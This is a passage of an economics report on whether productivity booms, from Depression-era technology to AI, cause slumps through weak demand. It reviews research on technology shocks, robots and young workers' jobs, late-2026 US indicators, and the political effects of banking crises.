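Ohanian also blames President Herbert Hoover's labour policy. In late 1929 Hoover persuaded large manufacturers to keep dollar wages fixed and share work among their staff. As prices fell, each hour of work became more expensive in real terms, so employers bought less of it. Ohanian (2009), in *What – or Who – Started the Great Depression?*, estimates that the policy accounts for much of the Depression's depth. The policy can't explain why countries without Hoover's programme had slumps too.

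Ohanian and Öztürk suggest that Hoover wanted high wages because pay had lagged so far behind productivity in the 1920s. The boom may therefore have made the slump worse by encouraging a bad policy. The policy also shows a weakness in underconsumptionist remedies, since higher wages support spending only if employers don't respond by cutting jobs.

### Machines kept improving

If productivity growth had caused the slump, faster productivity growth in the 1930s should have made recovery difficult. Yet Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, finds that output per hour in private businesses outside farming rose by almost 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. Factories finished electrifying, governments built roads and bridges, and the number of people working in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940.

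Field calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. Gerben Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer reject that ranking, using broader data and better measures of workers' skills. The argument here requires only substantial productivity growth during a recovery, so it doesn't depend on the ranking.

Productivity growth did slow the return of jobs. American output in 1937 was almost exactly the same as in 1929. At 3 percent a year, eight years of productivity growth would let firms produce that output with about 21 percent fewer hours. The labour force had also grown, and unemployment was still about 14 percent in 1937 by the usual estimate, which counts people on government work schemes as unemployed.

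Many people at the time blamed machines, and "technological unemployment" had become a common phrase by 1930. The historian Amy Sue Bix describes the dispute in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000). Sound films put cinema musicians out of work, dial telephones replaced operators, and new steel mills needed far fewer workers. Business leaders and scientists answered that inventions had created whole industries, such as cars and radio. A movement called Technocracy attracted wide attention in 1932 and 1933 by proposing that engineers run the economy.

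The Roosevelt administration set up a National Research Project in 1935 to study the question. Its staff wrote dozens of reports on how new techniques had changed employment in particular industries. Its director, David Weintraub, calculated in 1937 that output would have to rise about 20 percent above its 1929 level before unemployment fell back to its 1929 rate. The automation commission used similar reasoning in 1966. Weintraub's calculation shows how much growth the economy needed, but not why growth had been too slow.

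Congress held hearings on technology and jobs in 1940, again without settling the matter. In *The Technological Unemployment and Structural Unemployment Debates* (1996), the economist Gregory Woirol describes how the argument faded when war brought labour shortages. Unemployment fell below 2 percent by 1943, partly because millions of people had joined the armed forces. It was only about 4 percent in 1946, after most of them had come home. Employers still had the machines that had been blamed for unemployment in the 1930s, so the machines could not have been the cause.

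Delli Gatti and colleagues think the war raised spending, but also moved workers off farms and trained them for other jobs, while wartime saving gave them money to spend afterwards. This would explain why the slump didn't return when military spending fell. It also means extra demand might have ended the slump more slowly without help for people who needed to move.

### How much of the slump was due to productivity?

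Output fell by about 10 percent in 1930 and unemployment reached 8.9 percent, nearly the same as in the recession of 1921. The 1930 decline accounts for roughly a third of the fall in output by 1932. Most of 1930 came before the bank failures, so inequality, household debt and farm incomes are most plausible as causes of that year's decline. Even then, the Fed's higher interest rates, the stock-market crash and possibly Hoover's wage policy also contributed.

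The other two-thirds came while banks were failing, the money supply was shrinking and the Fed was defending gold. The two parts overlap, because farmers who could not repay their loans helped bring down rural banks. But governments and central banks had ways to stop the second part, and recovery came when they used them. The productivity boom can plausibly explain why so many American households were vulnerable to a recession, and perhaps some of the recession itself, but policy failure better explains why it became a depression.

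## Do productivity gains cost jobs in modern economies?

Productivity gains can reduce employment if spending doesn't keep up with them, as in the 1930s and the late 1950s. Studies of the decades since 1950 suggest that jobs are often lost this way in the first year or so after a gain. Over longer periods spending has more than kept up, though workers have received a smaller share of the income.

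### The first year or two

The effect of new technology on jobs is hard to measure because output per hour also changes for other reasons. For example, a shop sells more per worker when it gets busier. Economists therefore look for "technology shocks", which are unexpected changes in how much firms can produce with the same workers and equipment.

Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, identified technology shocks by assuming that only technology can permanently change output per hour. A burst of spending might raise output per hour for a year or two by keeping workers busier, but the effect fades. Galí statistically separated the permanent changes from the temporary ones and tracked hours worked after each. When technology improved, hours fell and stayed lower for some time, both in the United States and in most of the other large rich economies.

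Galí's explanation was that firms are slow to change their prices. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week. Better tools let each worker make 11 chairs instead of 10, so the factory needs only 91 workers to fill the same orders. It could keep all 100 workers busy by cutting its price and selling more chairs, but until it does, nine of them have nothing to do.

Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2006), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, measured technology more directly. They took the output growth that added workers and equipment could not explain, then removed the part due to people working harder, machines running longer, economies of scale and weak competition. When technology improved, firms at first used less labour and sharply cut business investment, while output barely changed. Several years later, labour and investment were back to normal and output was much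 higher.

An earlier version of the paper, Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), found that household spending rose at once. This doesn't fit the underconsumptionist account, in which laid-off workers stop buying and sales collapse. Business investment was weak instead, as one might expect if firms needed less equipment to fill their orders.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After A Technology Shock?*, got the opposite result with a method much like Galí's. After technology improved, hours, consumption and investment all rose, and inflation fell. The main difference was that Galí studied quarterly changes in hours, while they studied the level of hours per person, which can't drift up or down forever. They argued that looking only at changes had produced Galí's result. In *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock* (2004), they also found that hours rose when they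 used a 1999 version of Basu and colleagues' own technology measure.

In *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements*, John Fernald, one of Basu's co-authors, offered an explanation for the disagreement. American productivity grew quickly until the early 1970s, slowly until the mid-1990s, and then quickly again. Hours per person happened to follow a similar high-low-high pattern. Using a method based on the level of hours can make this coincidence look like an effect of technology. When Fernald allowed for the breaks in productivity growth, he found that hours fell after technology improved.

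Two other studies support Galí. Francis and Ramey (2005), in *Is the technology-driven real business cycle hypothesis dead?*, identified technology shocks in three ways and found that hours worked fell each time. Whelan (2009) used different data and different numbers of past quarters, and found that Galí's result held but Christiano and colleagues' result did not.

The evidence therefore leans towards an initial fall in hours, but weak demand may not be the cause. In a comment with the same title as Galí's paper, *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, Yi Wen showed that a standard model without slow-moving prices can also produce this fall. In such models people choose how much to work, and they may work less for a while when they expect to be richer later.

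### What the central bank does

If prices are slow to change, the central bank strongly influences what happens to jobs. In the chair example, the economy can make 10 percent more. If the bank cuts interest rates enough for people to buy 10 percent more, no worker has to leave. But inflation also responds slowly, so a bank that watches inflation may see little reason to cut rates, and the extra capacity may stand idle.

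*Technology Shocks and Monetary Policy* (Galí, López-Salido and Vallés, 2003) compares how the Federal Reserve responded to improvements in technology before and after 1979. Before 1979, its policy held output back when technology improved, and hours worked fell clearly. Under Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed from 1979 to 2006, spending kept up much better with what the economy could produce, and hours fell much less.

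This agrees with Fornaro and Wolf's conclusion that policy may decide whether automation leads to a slump or a boom. It also suggests that productivity gains should do more harm when interest rates are at their lower bound. Garín, Lester and Sims (2019) tested this in *Are Supply Shocks Contractionary at the ZLB?* and found instead that productivity gains raised output more while the Fed's rate was near zero after 2008 than at other times. That period lasted only seven years and its productivity gains were small, so the finding is weak evidence about a much larger shock from AI.

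### Where new jobs appear

Over decades, jobs lost in one industry can reappear in others. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, followed 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. In place of each industry's own productivity growth, they used growth in the same industry abroad, so that a local sales boom, in Swedish shops for example, wouldn't be mistaken for better technology. The table gives their rounded estimates of how productivity growth changed total employment and the labour share, in percent a year.

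| Where the effect appears | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| The industry that becomes more productive | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Industries that buy from it | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| Industries that sell to it | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| All industries, because total income is higher | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| Shifts between industries | not included | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.48 | −0.27 |

When an industry became more productive, the largest job gains were in the industries that bought from it. Cheaper transport and telephone calls, for instance, helped other service businesses expand and hire. Over the 37 years, the industries that became more productive lost jobs equal to about 8 percent of total employment, but the overall effect was a gain of about 18 percent.

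The gain from higher total income is less certain. Autor and Salomons estimated it from how industries tended to add 0.6 percent more jobs when income in the rest of the country rose by 1 percent. That tendency reflects every source of growth, including tax cuts and credit booms, and might be weaker when growth comes from automation. Without this row, there would still be a gain of 0.18 percent a year. A bigger problem is that their measure of productivity includes advances that replace no workers, such as a longer-lasting paint, so it can't isolate the effect of automation.

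Gains elsewhere did not offset the fall in labour's share of income. Productivity growth reduced that share by about 6 percentage points over 37 years, from an average of about 67 percent. Under the earlier rough estimates of how much workers and owners spend, such a shift would cut consumption by about 2 percent of national income. Other growth in spending could outweigh a cut that small over such a long period. Income in these countries shifted away from workers for good, but this did not come with a lasting shortage of jobs.

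### What if owners spend their profits elsewhere?

Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, traced how the gains from automation turn into local spending. They studied 238 regions in 27 European countries from 1999 to 2010, when computers were taking over routine work. They counted clerks and machine operators as routine workers and estimated three effects:

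1. Firms that sell beyond their own region replace routine workers with computers.
2. Their costs fall, so they cut prices, sell more and hire more people.
3. The extra sales raise local incomes. People spend some of this money on things like restaurants, schools and building work, which creates jobs there.

The third effect depends on what owners do with their profits. The main estimate assumes that owners live and spend their profits where they earn them. The alternative assumes that no profits come back as consumer spending in Europe.

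| Change in European jobs, millions | Owners spend all profits locally | Owners spend no profits in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Computers replace routine workers | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Cheaper products sell more | +9.1 | +9.1 |
| Local spending rises | +16.6 | +9.2 |
| Net change | +19.6 | +12.2 |
| Range covering 90 percent of estimates | 4.1 to 102.0 | −6.0 to 75.4 |

Without the owners' spending, the net gain in jobs shrinks by more than a third and is no longer clearly different from zero. If owners spent half their profits locally, the gain would be about 16 million jobs, assuming it rises in a straight line between the two estimates. In the lower estimate, spending from wages still created more jobs than computers replaced. The same may not be true of AI if it leaves workers with much less to spend.

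The totals are probably too high. The main estimate implies that this kind of automation accounts for most of the 23 million jobs these countries added. But where Gregory and colleagues predicted an extra percentage point of employment, regions gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The totals also depend on how many more people look for work when wages rise. With no limit on that number, the main estimate would be 61 million jobs. The published version, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage (2022), focuses on trade between regions and also finds that automation both displaced workers and created jobs.

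The raw data do support the pattern. Regions that began with more routine jobs lost jobs in industries such as manufacturing and finance but gained them in local services. Their total employment did about as well as that of other regions.

### Robots in American towns

The evidence on American industrial robots is less reassuring. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) links robots to job losses across 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. It measures each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. Using European adoption reduces the risk that local trouble, such as a badly run car plant, caused both the robots and the job losses. The more exposed areas had not been doing worse before 1990, and the results hold when Detroit is excluded.

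One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with areas with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of the losses were in shops, construction and personal services, which use few industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute these losses to people having less to spend as local employment and wages fell. This is direct evidence of the demand externality in the layoff trap, at least within a town.

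The national loss is smaller because some of the gains go to people elsewhere. If robots make cars cheaper, car buyers in every state have more money for other things. Owners across the country also share the profits. A comparison between towns doesn't measure gains that all of them receive, or the effects of national policies such as a cut in interest rates, which helps towns with and without robots.

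Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate the national effect, and found a loss of about 3.3 jobs per robot. The shared gains therefore offset a little under half of the local loss. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, which implies a loss of a little over 400,000 jobs among roughly 130 million workers. This figure depends on the model, in which everyone who wants work at the going wage has it. Employment falls because some people choose not to work at lower wages, so the model can't be used to test whether robots caused a shortage of total spending.

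Germany did better. Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that new service jobs there made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced. These estimates also come from a fairly calm period. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, found that the mix of American occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period since 1880. They see signs that the pace has picked up, including a fall of about 25 percent in retail sales jobs over a decade.

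### Do firms automate most in recessions?

Averages over many years can also hide sudden losses. Siu and Jaimovich found in *Jobless Recoveries* that American employment began to recover about four months after the end of three early recessions, but an average of 21 months after the end of the recent ones.

NBER's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* traces the delay to routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale, such as clerical and factory work. It finds that the routine jobs lost in these recessions did not return, while high-skill and low-skill jobs either did not shrink or soon recovered. Rosalsky reports a later estimate by the same researchers that 88 percent of the fall in the share of Americans with routine jobs between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or within months of them.

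A firm has good reasons to wait for a recession before it reorganises. Suppose it must stop work for a week to install a new system. That costs $100,000 in lost profit when sales are strong, but perhaps $20,000 when half the staff have little to do. Managers may also put off unpopular layoffs until they can blame the economy.

In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) looked for this behaviour in online job advertisements. They compared American cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with cities it hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit cities raised their requirements for education, experience and computer skills by more, and kept them higher until at least the end of 2015. The same cities and firms also invested more in equipment. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession had pushed employers to replace routine work with technology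 and hire higher-skilled workers to use it.

Employers may simply have become choosier because so many people were looking for work. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) found that employers relaxed their requirements as the job market improved between 2010 and 2014. When local unemployment fell by one percentage point, the share of job advertisements requiring a degree fell by about 0.27 points. The weak job market accounts for some of the rise in requirements, but not for the extra investment or the difference between cities that remained in 2015.

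Foote and Ryan (2015), in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, point out that middle-skill workers are concentrated in industries such as construction and manufacturing, which always shrink in recessions. Some of the timing that Siu and Jaimovich found therefore has nothing to do with machines.

The pattern also seems to be mainly American. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in an article also called *Jobless Recoveries*, studied recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011 to see whether technology had slowed the return of jobs in other rich countries. Outside the United States, employment recovered no more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, and industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did no worse than others. Since these countries had access to the same machines, technology alone can't explain the slow American recoveries.

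The recession of 2020 is another reason for doubt. Employers had a strong reason to automate while people could not work side by side, but government payments kept incomes high, and American employment returned to its earlier level by mid-2022. Employment took more than six years to recover from the 2007–09 recession, when the recovery in spending was much weaker.

### Why a downturn could speed up AI

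An ordinary recession could bring forward AI layoffs that would otherwise have taken years. AI may be easier to adopt in a recession than earlier machines were. To buy a robot, a firm needs cash or credit up front, and both are scarce in a recession. It can pay for an AI service monthly and avoid much of that upfront cost, though it still has to reorganise its work.

A crash in AI investment could have the same effect. Rosalsky notes that competition between AI companies could deny investors the profits they expect while making the technology cheaper for everyone else. The data centres would remain after their owners lost money, as railways did after the crash of 1873. AI-related companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars, and according to a J.P. Morgan analysis he cites, 42 of them produced about two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 since early 2024.

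But a recession would also leave firms with less money to experiment, and falling wages would make workers cheaper to keep. Rosalsky adds that AI may prove better at helping workers than at replacing them.

The timing of job losses matters even if a recession doesn't increase the number of jobs that AI eventually takes. Suppose AI removes 10 percent of jobs over ten years, while new work appears at a steady 1 percent a year. If the losses are spread evenly, new work absorbs them as they happen. If 88 percent of them come in a single recession year, 8.8 percent of workers lose their jobs and only 1 percent find new ones. Nearly 8 percent are left without work, and the backlog takes another nine years to clear. Lost wages would reduce spending during those years, which might slow the creation of new work.

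## Is there any sign of an AI-driven shortfall by late 2026?

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and financial markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December because prices were rising too fast. A demand shortfall would tend to cause higher unemployment and slower price rises. Labour's share of income is at a record low, but on a rough estimate, growth in AI investment has added more to spending than the recent loss of wages has removed.

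### What each event would look like

A slump caused by automation should bring down consumption, inflation and interest rates together. A crash in AI investment looks similar, except that investment falls first and profits fall with it, so labour's share of income may rise. If income moves to owners while everyone stays employed, the labour share falls and little else changes quickly. Hiring can also slow because few new workers are arriving, which leaves unemployment low and should push wages up.

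| | Automation slump | Investment crash | Shift to owners | Few new workers | United States, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises | Rises | Steady | Low | 4.0%, November |
| Labour share | Falls | Steady or rises | Falls | Steady or rises | 52.8%, April–June |
| Consumer spending after inflation | Falls | Falls | Grows slowly | Grows slowly | Flat, October |
| Inflation over a year | Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady or rises | 3.8%, October |
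| Long-term interest rates | Fall | Fall | Drift down | Steady | Up about 1 point over the year to October |
| Output per hour | Rises | Slows | Rises | Steady | Up 2.1% over the year to July–September |
| AI investment | May stay high | Collapses | May stay high | No clear effect | About 2.4% of GDP, 2026 |

The inflation and consumption figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), and the output-per-hour figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The last row is Wachter and Wachter's figure of $755 billion in spending by five large technology companies, divided by American output, although the companies spend some of that money abroad.

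### Strong demand and weak hiring

Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, and purchases by American households and firms grew at 5.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Chinn (2026) judged in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* that demand still had momentum, though estimates for the fourth quarter put both growth rates at 2.9 percent.

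Consumer spending has been weaker since the summer. After inflation, it rose by only 0.1 percent in September and did not grow in October. A jump in prices cut households' real income in September. Real income recovered in October, but part of the increase came from a one-time rebate of Medicare premiums, and people saved most of the increase. Falling incomes from AI layoffs don't explain these two weak months, though the weakness could be the start of something worse.

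Hiring looks worse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Unemployment fell anyway because 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The economist Carl Weinberg called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Dean Baker, co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to stop unemployment from rising (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

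Slow wage growth weakens Weinberg's explanation. If employers were competing for scarce workers, pay should be rising quickly, but hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Some people may also have stopped looking for work because they couldn't find any. But even if all one million missing workers were still looking, unemployment would be only about 4.6 percent, less than half the rate in Citrini's story. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) noted in February that job creation and labour force growth had both already been close to zero during 2025.

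The fall in the labour share best fits the underconsumptionist account, but most of it came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. Economists also disagree about how much of the long decline reflects automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how firms record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

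The labour share is probably still falling. It shrinks whenever firms' labour costs per unit of output grow more slowly than their prices. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that those costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter. Prices across the economy rose at about 1.8 percent. If that continued for a year, the labour share would fall by about 1.3 points, roughly half as fast as in Citrini's scenario.

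If workers spend 65 cents of each extra dollar and owners 32, as estimated earlier, a loss of 1.3 points would cut consumption by about 0.4 percent of output a year. The five companies' investment is growing from $381 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026, an increase of about 1.2 percent of output. Even if half of the increase went on imports or foreign data centres, the rest would more than cover the lost consumption.

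The bond market also shows no sign of a shortfall. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) says the interest rate on ten-year government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in a year. Baker says most people blame AI companies' borrowing, but he thinks investors may expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher. Under either explanation, idle savings do not appear to be pushing rates down. The Fed raised its rate in September, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and one of its governors, Christopher Waller, had signalled that he could support a half-point increase in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

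AI has added to inflation. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1 percent rate in the third quarter because data centres were buying so many chips. Expensive fuel has also raised prices, and it is hard to say how much of the remaining inflation comes from AI.

Britain looked closer to a demand shortfall at the start of 2026. The Office for National Statistics put unemployment at 5.2 percent in the last three months of 2025, the highest in nearly five years, and inflation fell to 3.0 percent in January. But the government had raised payroll taxes on employers in April 2025, which could explain much of the weak hiring even if AI played no part. In the euro area, unemployment was about 6 percent at the turn of the year, close to its record low. Companies there had access to the same AI models, so if AI were already displacing workers on a large scale, it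 would probably have been doing so there too.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National figures could hide losses in a few occupations. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then followed employment in each age group from late 2022 to mid-2025.

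Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of young software developers was nearly 20 percent below its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or check their work, and pay hardly changed.

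Critics point out that interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and a change in tax law had made it more expensive to employ programmers on research. Any of these would reduce hiring, and young people suffer first when hiring slows.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in different occupations at the same employer, so a bad year for the whole company can't explain their result. They found the same pattern when they left out technology firms. But their method can't rule out that higher interest rates made a company cut junior programmers more than junior receptionists.

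In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found a similar pattern with different data. They identified firms that had advertised for people to build AI into their work. After early 2023, those firms employed fewer junior staff than comparable firms, mainly because they hired fewer, while their number of senior staff kept growing. But the firms chose to adopt AI, and may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

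Other researchers have looked for effects on workers and found almost none. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. AI chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time on average, but the study ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread, and that the change had begun before the release.

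*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) found that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among those least exposed. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), whose authors work for the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. It did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people.

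These findings are compatible because American statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never found work as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. A hiring freeze can therefore hurt young people without raising measured unemployment in exposed occupations. Reuters reported that in November 2026 Barr also saw signs of AI replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, as well as evidence that it was adding jobs elsewhere.

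Even on the most pessimistic reading, the effect on total demand has been tiny. Suppose 2.5 million Americans aged 22 to 25 would have worked in the most exposed occupations, and 13 percent of them lost jobs paying $50,000. Their lost pay would total about $16 billion a year, or 0.05 percent of American output. The effect would be roughly fifty times larger if workers of every age in half of all jobs lost work at the same rate, but no study has found losses on anything like that scale.

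Most of these studies use data from 2025 or earlier, before AI agents could reliably finish a day's work on their own. They are better evidence about chatbots than about the systems companies are installing now.

### Call centres

Customer service is one of the easiest jobs to hand over to a chatbot, so the effects of AI should appear there early. The workforce data company Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment has fallen 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

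That is less than 2 percent a year. Call centre workers quit at a far higher rate, so employers can reduce staff without laying anyone off. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half the workers who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. In the layoff trap, replacing only part of workers' lost wages is enough to make firms automate too much, but the amounts are still small.

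The Philippines, whose call centres serve much of the English-speaking world, is a surprising exception. Its industry association told The Straits Times that contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Cheaper service may have attracted more customers, or foreign companies may have moved jobs there to save money before using AI to automate them. In the second case, employment there could keep growing for a while and then fall quickly.

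### Do high earners do most of the spending?

Investors often explain strong consumption by saying that the top tenth of earners now account for half of it. The figure comes from Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who estimated their share at about 49 percent in the second quarter of 2025, up from around 36 percent three decades earlier. The share is much lower in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Expenditure Survey, where the top tenth accounted for roughly a quarter of spending in 2023 and the top fifth for about 39 percent.

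The survey asks households what they buy. It probably understates spending by rich households, which are less likely to answer and tend to leave out some purchases. Zandi starts from income and subtracts an estimate of saving, which he derives from changes in wealth. He will overstate rich households' spending if he credits them with too little saving.

A simple check suggests that 49 percent is too high. American households spend about nine-tenths of their disposable income on consumption. To do 49 percent of the spending, the top tenth would need about 45 percent of all disposable income even if they saved nothing, and official estimates of their share are well below that. They could make up the difference by selling shares or borrowing, which don't count as disposable income, but only on a very large scale. The true share is probably between a quarter and a half, so "most" is an exaggeration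 unless "high earners" includes many more people than the top tenth.

Most high earners are workers themselves, so this concentration of spending does not prove, as people sometimes assume, that the economy can manage without ordinary workers' wages. A lawyer or a software manager on $300,000 a year is in the top tenth because of a salary, which AI could threaten sooner than a plumber's. If high earners really do half the spending, automating well-paid office work would reduce demand more than the average labour share suggests, while a boom in share prices would support it more.

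### If the AI boom ends first

By late 2026, AI was supporting demand, partly through direct investment. In the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and spending on computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent, according to the first official estimate, reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026). Business investment is about a seventh of the economy, so it contributed nearly 2 percentage points to growth before subtracting imported equipment. Baker finds that almost all of this came from AI. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and home building also fell.

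The other support was share prices. Baker thinks stock-market gains drove most of the recent growth in consumption, in line with Bigot and Espic's estimate for 2025. If he is right, consumption would weaken once share prices stopped rising, even without a crash.

The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index that includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record. By December 4 it was slightly lower. According to 24/7 Wall St., shares in chip makers lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

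As a rough calculation, suppose a full crash led the five companies to halve their investment, a cut of about $375 billion. If half of that would have gone on imports or foreign projects, American output would fall by about 0.6 percent. If share owners also lost $10 trillion, they would spend $160 billion less, or 0.5 percent of output, at the earlier estimate of 1.6 cents per dollar of wealth. The combined loss would be 1.1 percent, and perhaps 1.5 to 2 percent once people who had lost income cut their own spending. That would roughly stop growth in an economy growing at 2 percent a year, even if AI had replaced no workers.

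The crash in internet shares after 2000 is the closest precedent. The Nasdaq lost 78 percent of its value by October 2002, business investment slumped, and unemployment eventually rose from about 4 percent to 6.3 percent. Consumption kept growing, partly because the Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1 percent and home buyers borrowed heavily.

A fall in share prices doesn't always cause a recession. The Nasdaq fell by a third in 2022, much further than in the autumn of 2026, and unemployment stayed below 4 percent. But in 2022 American households still had large savings from the pandemic. In October 2026 they were saving only 4.1 percent of their disposable income, which gives them less room to keep spending if their shares lose value.

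The Fed also starts from a harder position than in 2000. It could cut its rate by almost 4 percentage points before reaching zero, less than it cut in either of the downturns that began in 2001 and 2007. With inflation at 3.8 percent, it might hesitate to cut until spending had fallen. A crash would bring inflation down, but probably only after people had started losing their jobs.

An investment crash and an automation slump would be hardest to tell apart in their second year. If equipment orders and data-centre construction fell before office layoffs rose, disappointment with AI would be the more likely cause. But employers under pressure to save money might then replace staff with AI, as they seem to have done with earlier technology in some American recessions, and those layoffs would look much like the ones Citrini imagined.

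## How do job losses and slumps change politics?

The Great Depression cut German output by about 16 percent between 1929 and 1932, and American output by nearly twice as much. Yet Germans made the Nazis their largest party, while Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt and re-elected him in 1936 with 61 percent of the vote. The depth of a slump is therefore a poor guide to its political effects, which also depend on whether banks fail, how long the bad years last and what the government does for people who lose out.

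### Banking crises and ordinary recessions

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) compared politics before and after banking crises, using 827 national elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. Their data on extreme parties start in 1919. The far right won about 6 percent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. Allowing for growth and inflation, they estimate that its vote rose by about 30 percent, equivalent to a party going from 10 percent to 13. The far left made no comparable gain, even with Italy's Five Star Movement counted as far left.

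Governing also became harder. After crises since 1950, governing parties' share of the vote was 4.4 percentage points lower than usual, and parliaments had about one more party. In data from 1919 to 2012, general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year before a crisis to almost 3 a year after.

Ordinary recessions had little or no effect of this kind. Even very deep slumps did much less political damage if banks survived. Funke and colleagues suggest several reasons in their summary of the work, *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015). Voters may blame a banking crisis on greed and bad policy but see an oil shock as bad luck. Government rescues of banks are unpopular, and borrowers and lenders fight over who takes the losses. These explanations are plausible but untested.

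A crash in AI shares would not automatically count as a financial crisis for Funke and colleagues, who leave out stock-market crashes that don't bring down banks. The record suggests a limited political effect if shareholders took most of the losses, as they did after 2000, but the effect could be much larger if borrowers defaulted and caused lenders to fail, as in Citrini's story. A slump caused by automation is harder to classify because it could begin without any bank failing, yet voters could easily blame it on a few rich companies.

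The far right's gains usually faded, and after eight years they were no longer clearly different from zero. This is less reassuring if they faded because jobs and incomes recovered, since that recovery might not happen after a lasting fall in the labour share.

### Which democracies turned to fascism?

The table shows how extreme parties did in seven countries during the 1930s, using figures from *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2012). "Fascist" includes other far-right parties that wanted to overthrow the political system.

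| Percent of the vote | Fascist, last election before the slump | Fascist, later peak | Communist, last election before the slump | Communist, later peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6 | 43.2 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
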